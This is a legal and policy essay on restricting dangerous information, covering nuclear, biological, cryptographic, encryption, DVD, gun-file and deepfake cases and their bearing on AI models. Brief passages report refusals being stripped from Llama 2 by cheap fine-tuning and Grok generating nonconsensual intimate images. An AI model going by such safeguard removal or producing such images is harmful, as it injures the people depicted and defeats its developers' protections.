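The American government used the born-secret rule against a publisher in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written an article to show how much anyone could learn about the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish it, and the government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to block publication.

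American law has a very strong presumption against prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were history, while this article described a weapon, and because in 1979 the government could point to a statute that authorised an injunction. The magazine replied that Morland had used public material, and the government answered that the way he had combined it was itself restricted.

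The judge did not think the article was a set of instructions for amateurs, but he accepted that it might help a medium-sized country move faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage a precious right, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted the injunction in March.

No higher court ruled on his reasoning. In September, after the appeal judges had heard argument but before they ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November. The born-secret rule is therefore still law, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it can apply to a private citizen's own work.

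The weakness in Judge Warren's comparison is that a judge who weighs a publication against annihilation, however unlikely, will almost always rule against the publication. He needed to ask how much risk the article added beyond what people could already do without it. Later writers on AI call this the *marginal risk* of a release. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would first have needed an atomic bomb, scarce materials and a large engineering programme, none of which a magazine could supply. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build one. Possession rules work for uranium because it is scarce, and that scarcity also made it less important to keep the article secret.

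### Speech that helps criminals

Most cases about harmful speech concern persuasion, not instruction. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. That test is very hard to meet with a book, because readers have time to think.

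A manual doesn't need to persuade anyone, though, and may be most useful to a reader who has already decided to act. In 1993 a hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following advice from a book called *Hit Man*. Relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The publisher argued that *Brandenburg* protected the book. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) and let the lawsuit go ahead, reasoning that the constitution does not protect detailed help with murder merely because the help is given in words.

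The ruling is narrower than it seems because the publisher, to get an early decision on the constitutional point, had conceded that it knew criminals would use the book and intended them to. The publisher settled in 1999, before trial, so no jury had to decide whether a publisher who made no such concession intended murder. Writing for a free-speech group, Tone (2026) notes in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that the case remains controversial among First Amendment advocates.

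Courts usually protect general information even when relying on it injures the reader. Tone recounts *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two foragers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because liability would deter people from writing about risky subjects. Tone distinguishes explaining in general terms how people commit a crime from knowingly coaching someone through a particular one. In this view, an AI developer will seldom know enough about any single user to be knowingly coaching a crime.

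The law professor Eugene Volokh tried to draw a general rule from these scattered cases in his article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). Most speech that helps criminals also helps other people. A newspaper story about a flaw in a lock, for example, helps burglars but also warns owners. Volokh doubted that intent could separate good publishers from bad ones. Two people may post the same page knowing that some readers will misuse it, and the harm is the same whether or not they want that. A jury that has to guess which of them wanted it is likely to convict the one whose opinions it dislikes.

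He would therefore allow punishment in only three situations. A speaker may be guilty if he tells a few people he knows are likely to commit the crime. Someone who publishes to everyone may be guilty if the information has almost no lawful use, as with a stolen password. He would also allow punishment for sharing information that could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack, even if it also has good uses.

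That last exception matters most for weapons of mass destruction, but it is open to a serious objection. It would let a government punish an honest scientist for publishing something true and useful because officials predict that unidentified readers will misuse it. The American courts refused to accept such a prediction in the abuse-image cases. Much of the evidence would also be secret, so the publisher could hardly contest it, and officials would have every reason to err towards suppressing the work. The *Progressive* case fits this description closely.

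A defender of Volokh can reply that waiting for proof is reasonable when the worst result is one more crime, but not when it is an epidemic, and that one doubtful prediction in 1979 does not make every such prediction wrong. The reply is strong, but it justifies an exception only for a short list of subjects. Even then, the government should have to show, to someone who can check, that the particular information would remove a real obstacle, not just that the subject is frightening.

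### The bird flu papers

Scientists and officials had to make that judgement without a court in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses to watch for. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

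In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals print the papers' conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel anyone, but the journals held the papers back. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in experiments of this kind, which lasted about a year. In March the board considered revised versions with clearer information about the risks. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The journals had published both in full by the summer.

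The reversal came partly because public health laboratories needed the details and nobody had set up a workable way to send them only to some scientists. The board had also come in very late, after the viruses had been made, Fouchier had spoken about his results at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts. Governments concluded that they should review such research earlier. In 2012 the US adopted a policy for reviewing it before and during the work, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused new funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. These were rules on creation, though they applied only to scientists who wanted government money. A rule on creation is easier to justify for these experiments than for a dangerous manuscript, because the experiment makes a new virus that could escape by accident even if everyone involved is honest and discreet.

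Export law complicates selective sharing. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad for publication, and he applied under protest. American rules also require licences for passing some information about dangerous pathogens to foreigners, but the Commerce Department's rules exclude information that is already public (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). Giving controlled information to a foreign citizen counts as an export even within the same American office. Perversely, a researcher may therefore need a licence to show an unpublished finding to one trusted foreign colleague, but not to discuss it once it is public.

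AI companies face this problem when they test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. Many of the best testers are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. The Commerce Department requires no licence for many exchanges with citizens of allied countries, but the State Department's stricter rules on military agents have almost no exceptions. A company can leave its foreign experts out, delay its product or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests.

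The same rules also give companies a reason to test, because releasing a public model that gives controlled information to foreigners might violate them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to keep the controls but add a narrow exemption for safety testing, with checks on the people and organisations involved. That seems reasonable, because a rule on dangerous information should not make it hardest to share with the people who are trying to reduce the danger.

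### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages, payments and passwords private. Researchers test it by trying to break it and publishing what they find. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish them at little risk.

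Later findings were more serious. On 2 December the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but urged a faster move to *post-quantum* methods, which rest on different mathematics. They did not say which existing methods were weak.

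Months of private talks preceded this announcement. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

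VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused, but two unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, say all three did. One says Anthropic had held off since October, and both say Google's work almost stopped in November. They also say the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

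The companies' public account is about distribution. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

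Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts restrictions on disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling the government first and allowing time for repairs when a discovery threatens systems in use. But it argues that discoveries in mathematics will not stay inside one country or a few companies, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the government should decide how such research proceeds and who sees what.

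A pause in bird flu research can prevent an altered virus from being made, and therefore from escaping. A mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, as the companies point out, so a pause delays its discovery but does not remove the danger. The delay may still be worthwhile, because spies cannot steal a method that nobody has worked out, and defenders can start replacing what is vulnerable without knowing the details of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

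How much time a pause gains depends on how soon somebody else would find the same thing. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a capable rival could too, though both had models stronger than any publicly released. A pause can also slow defence, because the post-quantum methods everyone is being told to adopt need testing by the strongest available attackers before the whole internet relies on them. The HAWK result is an example of such testing. A short pause on building attacks against systems now in use is therefore defensible, but halting all AI research on cryptography would probably do more harm than good.

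Secrecy about the findings can also do harm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes experts guessing in public which methods are weak. He fears that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and cause failures. He says it would be unwise and futile to tell the companies to stop their research. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so a right to see findings first would let it exploit a flaw before anyone repaired it. A civilian body that could read the findings and had no use for the attacks would be a better judge of when to publish.

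So far the companies appear to have acted on a request, and no court has had to rule on it. A binding ban on publishing such findings would face the same presumption that the ban against *The Progressive* faced. Judge Warren could rely on a statute Congress had written for nuclear secrets, but Congress has written no equivalent for mathematics.

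## Check whether the act can be detected and stopped: encryption, copy protection and gun files

An injunction held back the hydrogen bomb article for about six months, partly because few people had a copy. A computer file is much harder to hold back, because thousands of people may have it by the time anyone objects.

American authorities and companies have fought for years over encryption software, a program that unlocks DVDs, and plans for printable guns. Determined people kept all of these files, but the rules changed what companies supplied and therefore what most people had on their computers.

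### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government controlled strong encryption as a munition, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide from American spies. Americans could write, use and share encryption programs with one another, but they generally needed a licence to send one abroad. The government was therefore restricting a form of distribution.

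In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, by giving it to friends to put online. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that one friend posted it to a network that political activists used worldwide. Another posted it to an internet newsgroup and, at Zimmermann's request, marked it "US only", but nothing stopped people abroad from downloading it. Volunteers soon improved the program, and by September 1992 there was a version in ten foreign languages, according to Zimmermann (2021).

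Prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the arms export law, and he says the investigation made PGP more popular. In January 1996 they announced that they would not charge him. Throughout the investigation, he said that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The main legal question was whether posting software online counts as exporting it, and the writer Simson Garfinkel complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that the government still had not clearly ruled on it.

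The rule also had a large gap, because it covered code on a disk or a website but not on paper. Zimmermann described a plan to print PGP's code as a book, which a buyer abroad could scan back into a computer. He thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that Americans could find in any library.

Software companies with an address and shareholders had to follow the export rules. Browser makers such as Netscape offered 128-bit encryption in the United States and a weaker version abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, few enough for computers to try them all, and in 1995 a French researcher found one this way in eight days with about 120 machines. The government gradually allowed full-strength connections for foreign customers of banks, and then of online shops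 and insurers. It lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

For several years, the rule worked on people who used whatever encryption came with their computer. It did little about the smugglers and terrorists officials had cited to justify it, since they could download PGP. The weak versions also remained a risk after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export keys, so an attacker could force a supposedly secure connection to use one.

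### DVD copying

In 1997 film studios began selling DVDs encrypted with a scheme called CSS. They gave the keys only to DVD player manufacturers that promised to keep them secret. A year later Congress supported such digital locks with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a film. It also forbids making, importing, offering or supplying a tool for breaking such locks. The ban covers a tool if it is designed mainly to break locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for breaking them.

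In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online extracted the decryption keys from a licensed DVD player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that copies a film from a DVD to a hard drive without the copy protection. He seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS online that November with an article about it. His website was one of hundreds that posted the program around the end of the year, according to the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Film studios wrote to many of these sites demanding that they remove it. When some refused, the studios sued, and a trial judge ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it.

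The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001, more than two years after DeCSS first appeared. It quoted the trial judge's observation that everyone who receives the program can pass on perfect copies, making its spread potentially "exponential rather than linear". The judge treated this as a reason to allow the ban, because publishing the tool leads so quickly to people using it, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that a court can act in time.

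The ban worked much better against businesses. 321 Studios sold a popular program for copying DVDs until a federal judge ordered it to stop in 2004, and the company closed that summer. In 2009 another judge blocked RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, even though the program added its own copy protection to every copy. Free programs that unlock DVDs have remained online, so determined users could still copy them, but the ban kept a "copy this DVD" button out of the software that came with ordinary computers.

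It is hard to say how much copying this prevented. File-sharing networks were growing at the same time, and one person with DeCSS could unlock a film for millions of people who had never heard of the program.

The ban also affected people with good reasons to break a lock. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people who need to do so for a lawful use. The exemption covers breaking the lock but not supplying the tool, so someone allowed to unlock a film may still be unable to get the software.

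### Printable guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make on a 3D printer. The gun has no serial number, so the police cannot trace it. The State Department, citing the arms export rules it had once applied to encryption, told the company to take the files down while it considered whether they needed a licence. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days.

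The federal government settled with the company in 2018, but the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a continuing fight with New Jersey. That July the state's attorney general told the company to stop publishing the files for New Jersey residents. In November the state made it an offence to print a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence. It also made it an offence to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make one, if the recipient is in New Jersey and has no such licence. The state therefore restricted the creation of guns and the distribution of files, but neither rule punished simply possessing a file. In 2022 New Jersey raised the file offence from the third degree to the second, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

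The rules considerably changed the behaviour of a company whose purpose is to spread gun designs. It took the files off its website, mailed them to customers on memory sticks for a few months, and went back online in 2020 with a screening system. It now refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, and everyone outside the United States.

New Jersey residents can still get files from someone who does not screen recipients. Other designers have since released designs for better guns than the Liberator, including the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that rebels in Myanmar have carried. A rule on files alone seems very unlikely to stop a determined person. The offence of printing a gun gives the police another chance to intervene, because they seldom see a download but may well find a gun without a serial number.

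### Code as speech

All these disputes reached American appeals courts, because a program is text as well as a tool. Programmers write *source code*, which other programmers can read, and another program translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. If source code is speech, a government needs good reasons to restrict it and even stronger ones to require a licence before publication.

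Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method as a doctoral student and wanted to publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence for his paper, his source code and a set of instructions in English, though they later exempted the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher held for a divided court that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, and that the licence was therefore a prior restraint.

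The scheme was unlawful mainly because of its procedure. Officials had no clear criteria, could refer an application to the President with no deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. A valid scheme would have had to set a short, fixed time limit, provide quick review by a judge, and require the government to go to court and prove its case. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software expresses nothing.

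Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had focused on the few academics who discuss encryption code, when nearly everyone else who receives it wants to run it. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though later courts still discuss its reasoning.

Officials let Peter Junger, a law professor, export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he would have needed a licence to send the same code electronically. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it. A court weighing the government's reasons for a rule still considers what the code can do, but the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially. Martin's court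 sent the case back without applying this test because the government had just relaxed the export rules.

That test is difficult for any rule on files to meet. Once people abroad can download strong encryption from foreign websites, it is hard to show that keeping it off one professor's page will make much difference.

The Second Circuit demanded less of the government in Corley's case. It agreed that DeCSS was partly speech but found that Congress's ban targeted what the program does, not the information it conveys to a reader. The ban therefore only had to serve a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The trial judge had set a stricter test for links, requiring clear evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the linked page had the tool, knew it was illegal to offer it, and kept the link in order to spread it.

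The Third Circuit went further in February 2026, when it ruled on New Jersey's law in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, is not speech. Earlier courts had compared code with a musical score, which most people also can't read. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, while code can make a machine do something. Robbing a bank can teach someone else how to rob one, but that doesn't give anyone the right to do it. Krause added that laws against spreading viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate the Constitution.

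A publisher claiming protection must now explain what kind of code it has, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed had listed its file types and called them expressive. It declined the trial court's offer to let it add details, so it lost, and the judges never decided whether gun files are speech.

Everytown Law, a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, therefore overstates the ruling in the title of its statement, *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. Another publisher could file a better complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as somewhat helpful to technology companies because it confirms that code can be speech if a judge finds it expressive enough.

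The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. The company then asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about whether code that communicates something must also be expressive in some further way to count as speech. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but it filed a response on 25 November after the Court asked for one, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

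Under *Junger*, the government must show that its rule will work, whereas under the Third Circuit's approach, the publisher must first show that its code expresses something. If the publisher cannot, the First Amendment does not require the government to show anything about the rule's effects. Courts could treat model weights quite differently under the two approaches because nobody can read weights as programmers read source code.

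### Hacking tools

A program that searches a network for weak passwords is useful both to an intruder and to the person the owner hired to keep intruders out. In 2001 Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, withdrew a paper on flaws in a music-protection scheme after the record industry warned that publishing it might break the DMCA. He presented it a few months later, after suing. Laws on hacking tools need to avoid deterring researchers like Felten, and two such laws do this in different ways.

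The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on computer crime. Article 6 requires its members to punish anyone who makes, sells, imports or distributes a program designed or adapted mainly for crimes such as breaking into computers, if they intend it to be used for such a crime. Possession with the same intent is also an offence, though a country may require that the person hold several such items. The article expressly exempts acts without a criminal purpose, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Members can opt out of much of the article, but they must punish the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and access codes.

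Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, has no exception for research. It covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool intending it to be used for a computer crime, and anyone who obtains one to commit such a crime or to supply it for one. It also covers anyone who supplies a tool merely believing that somebody is likely to use it that way. Taken literally, that could include a researcher who publishes a good testing tool on a website they know criminals also read.

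Guidance softens this by directing prosecutors to consider whether the supplier developed the tool solely for crime, whether shops sell it openly, and whether many people use it legitimately. The treaty protects researchers better because they can read the exception before they publish and don't have to rely on a prosecutor's good sense. The British wording is more useful against a supplier who sells to obvious criminals and deliberately avoids asking what they want the tool for.

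Both laws can be used against a seller who equips amateurs, but they do little about a state's own hackers, who can write their tools in private. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, ran a service that let paying customers knock websites offline, and they used it for about 1.7 million attacks. He pleaded guilty to offences that included supplying a tool for computer crime, and a court jailed him in 2017. Most of his customers presumably could not have built the service themselves.

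### One leak among many actors

Rules on files repeatedly fail to stop determined people, but they work to some extent on everyone else. Whether that is enough depends on whether one person with the file can do all the harm or the harm grows as more people use it.

To start with single-holder harm, suppose a rule requires everyone who has a dangerous file to keep it private for a year. Each holder complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one public leak lets the person who will do the damage get the file. With *n* holders, the chance of no leak is 0.99ⁿ.

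| Actors | Expected leaks if each complies with probability 0.99 | Chance of no leak at 0.99 | Chance of no leak at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 37% |

With ten actors, the rule has about a 90% chance of lasting the year. With 1,000, it is practically certain to fail, even though 99% of people obey it. To keep the chance at 90% with 1,000 actors, each actor's yearly risk of a leak would have to be about one in 9,500, which few laws are likely to achieve.

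More time has the same effect as more actors. If ten actors each have a 99% chance of complying in any given year, the chance of five years without a leak is about 60%.

Assuming independence can also overstate the chance of a leak. If actors tend to fail together, perhaps because they all bought the same faulty security software, the leaks are concentrated in a few bad years and the other years are safer. If all 1,000 always succeeded or failed together, the chance of no leak would be 99%. The calculation also covers only whether the file stays private. A leak may not lead to a catastrophe, because someone with a leaked recipe for a pathogen still needs DNA, equipment and skill.

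For volume harm, take the same 1,000 actors and an app that undresses people in photographs. About ten of them will leak it. Suppose 100,000 people would use the app if ordinary app stores carried it, and each would harm one victim. The leaked copies are on obscure websites and take some skill to run, so only 5,000 people use them. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule can prevent 95,000 of 100,000 harms even if the app is almost certain to leak.

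The result depends on the leaked copies staying inconvenient to use. If each of the 5,000 users also served ten other people, as the "providers" on 4chan did for people who posted requests, the number of victims would go back up to 55,000. A rule against volume harm therefore has to cover both the file and services that use it for others.

### How many actors there are in AI

The number of actors depends on what part of AI the rule covers. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all trained models at or fairly near the frontier, and a generous list might be twice as long. A rule on training such models, or on first releasing them, is therefore close to the top row of the table.

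But the top row assumes that the rule binds every actor. Several of these companies release weights on purpose, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). If nine developers each comply with probability 0.99, but the tenth intends to publish and works in a country without the rule, the chance of no release is zero. Having few developers makes a rule easier to enforce only if all their governments adopt it.

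The number of actors also stays small only for the newest models. Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so a rule that covers ten actors at first may need to cover a hundred a few years later.

Fine-tuning is far cheaper. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one graphics chip and less than $200. Anyone with a few hundred dollars and some patience could do the same, so a rule on making fine-tunes belongs in the bottom row or well below it. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model versions with the safeguards deliberately removed.

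A possession rule would have to cover a very large number of people. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. Many of those downloads were surely repeats or automated systems fetching the same file, but even one separate person per thousand would make a million holders. New models also spread quickly. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

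If others keep publishing their models, a closed developer's caution can help only until open models catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch put the average gap at about three months on a broad index of ability. The two estimates measure different things, and one strong release can change either of them, but both put the gap at under two years.

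A company that keeps a dangerous capability on its own servers may therefore gain only a few months of protection against harm that a single person with it could cause, before a model that anyone can download has it too. Unless someone uses those months to repair vulnerable software or get more DNA suppliers to screen their orders, the company has only postponed the danger.

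## Decide how to treat harmful outputs

A government can regulate what people produce with a model even when anyone can download it, but it must first decide who produced a given output. If a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a hosted chatbot and asks for a nude version, the producer could be the man, who chose the victim, or the company, whose model made the picture.

### Who creates an output

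A law that treats the user as the creator applies whether the model runs on a company's server or the user's own laptop, but it is hard to enforce because the police have to find many people who act in private. A law that treats the provider as the creator applies to a few companies with records, money and engineers, and each can change what its model does for every user at once. But when someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is no provider to regulate.

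A law can also make the user and the provider responsible for different things. The user usually intends the particular picture, but the provider knows only that some users will ask for such pictures. A crime that requires intent therefore seldom fits the provider, whereas a duty to take reasonable precautions does. That duty would also cover cases where the user is innocent, such as when someone asks for a holiday picture and the model removes the subject's clothes without being told to.

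In the United States, the answer also affects who can sue. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally stops people from suing a website over what its users post, but it does not cover material that the website helped create. Victims can argue that xAI's model made Grok's pictures, and xAI can answer that it only carried out its users' requests. Masnick (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt that xAI sued a user in July 2026 over abuse images made with Grok, while others were suing xAI over Grok's pictures.

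### Sexual images of adults

Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime in England and Wales. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intentionally created something that looks like a photograph or film of the victim in an intimate state, that the victim did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant showed the image to anyone or wanted to hurt the victim. A reasonable excuse is a defence, but the defendant has to prove it. The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine, or both.

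The request offence applies even if nobody makes the picture, and wherever the person asked is. Accepting an offer to make one counts as a request, and so does posting a request that anyone can answer. The offence would therefore cover people who post a photograph on 4chan and ask others to make the picture. But the Act describes requests to people, so a private prompt to a chatbot may not count. Prosecutors would more naturally charge the chatbot's user with creating the picture and treat the chatbot as a tool.

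Congress chose to punish publication. Since 19 May 2025, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent. The offense covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult, in order to frighten or blackmail someone, carries up to 18 months.

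These pictures show a real person, unlike those in *Anderegg*, so publishing them causes direct harm. The case for punishing private creation is less direct, because the victim may never learn that the picture exists. Supporters of the British offence can reply that making the picture already violates her, and that its maker can release it in seconds. The American offence of threatening to publish deals with blackmail, but it gives the police no reason to act before someone makes a threat.

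A creation offence is most useful when police find a picture on a seized phone but cannot show who posted it. The court can also confiscate the phone. Because victims often find out late, prosecutors have up to three years to bring a charge, but they must do so within six months of having enough evidence.

The first conviction under the American Act came in spring 2026, when James Strahler, an Ohio man, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child abuse. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a sentence of 15 years. The Act allows at most three years for a publication offence, so the other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and harassed his victims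 with calls, texts and online posts. Such contact makes a culprit easier to find. Experts in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

### Removal within 48 hours

A prosecution can take a year, and the picture may spread the whole time. Both countries therefore require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report.

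The American duty to remove such pictures took effect on 19 May 2026. The victim, or someone acting for her, must sign a request, identify the picture and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. According to the FTC (2026), penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, so ignoring 100 valid requests could cost a company about $5.3 million.

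ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC has sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites. In the template letter, FTC staff describe the recipient as a platform that is covered by the Act and has failed to comply. A website could dispute that it is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025) describes the covered services as those that mainly feature content from users, and a generator that shows each picture only to the customer may not fit. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform by early December 2026.

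Britain's duty began on 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It covers search engines as well as platforms and extends to pictures that are "substantially the same" as the reported one. A cropped or recoloured copy would probably count in Britain but not under the American wording. A British platform may leave the picture up if it believes the picture is not an illegally shared intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for the subject.

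The maximum fine is 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, and the UK government says services that fail to act could also be blocked. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says executives could go to prison if the regulator, Ofcom, orders their company to remove such images and it refuses without a reasonable excuse.

### What each rule could do about Grok

Most of these rules were not yet in force when Grok posted the pictures on X in late December 2025 and early January 2026. The American publication offence and a British offence of sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, already applied. Parliament had passed the creation offence in 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says the Grok controversy prompted them to do so. The prime minister announced the 48-hour rule on 18 February,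 according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*.

If the same thing happened again now, each rule would apply to a different part of it.

| Rule | Whom it could reach | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| British creation offence | The user who prompts for the picture, even if nobody posts it | A company that did not intend the particular picture |
| American publication offence | A person who knowingly posts or reposts the picture | A user who keeps the picture to himself |
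| American removal duty | X, after a valid request | The picture's first hours online, and altered copies |
| British removal duty | X and search engines, after a report | The picture's first hours online |

The publication offence is harder to apply to Grok, because the chatbot's own account posted the pictures. A user could say that he only asked for a picture, and xAI could say that nobody at the company knew about it. A prosecutor might answer that the user knew Grok would reply in public and used it to publish the picture. A legislature could settle this by stating that causing an automated system to post a picture counts as publishing it.

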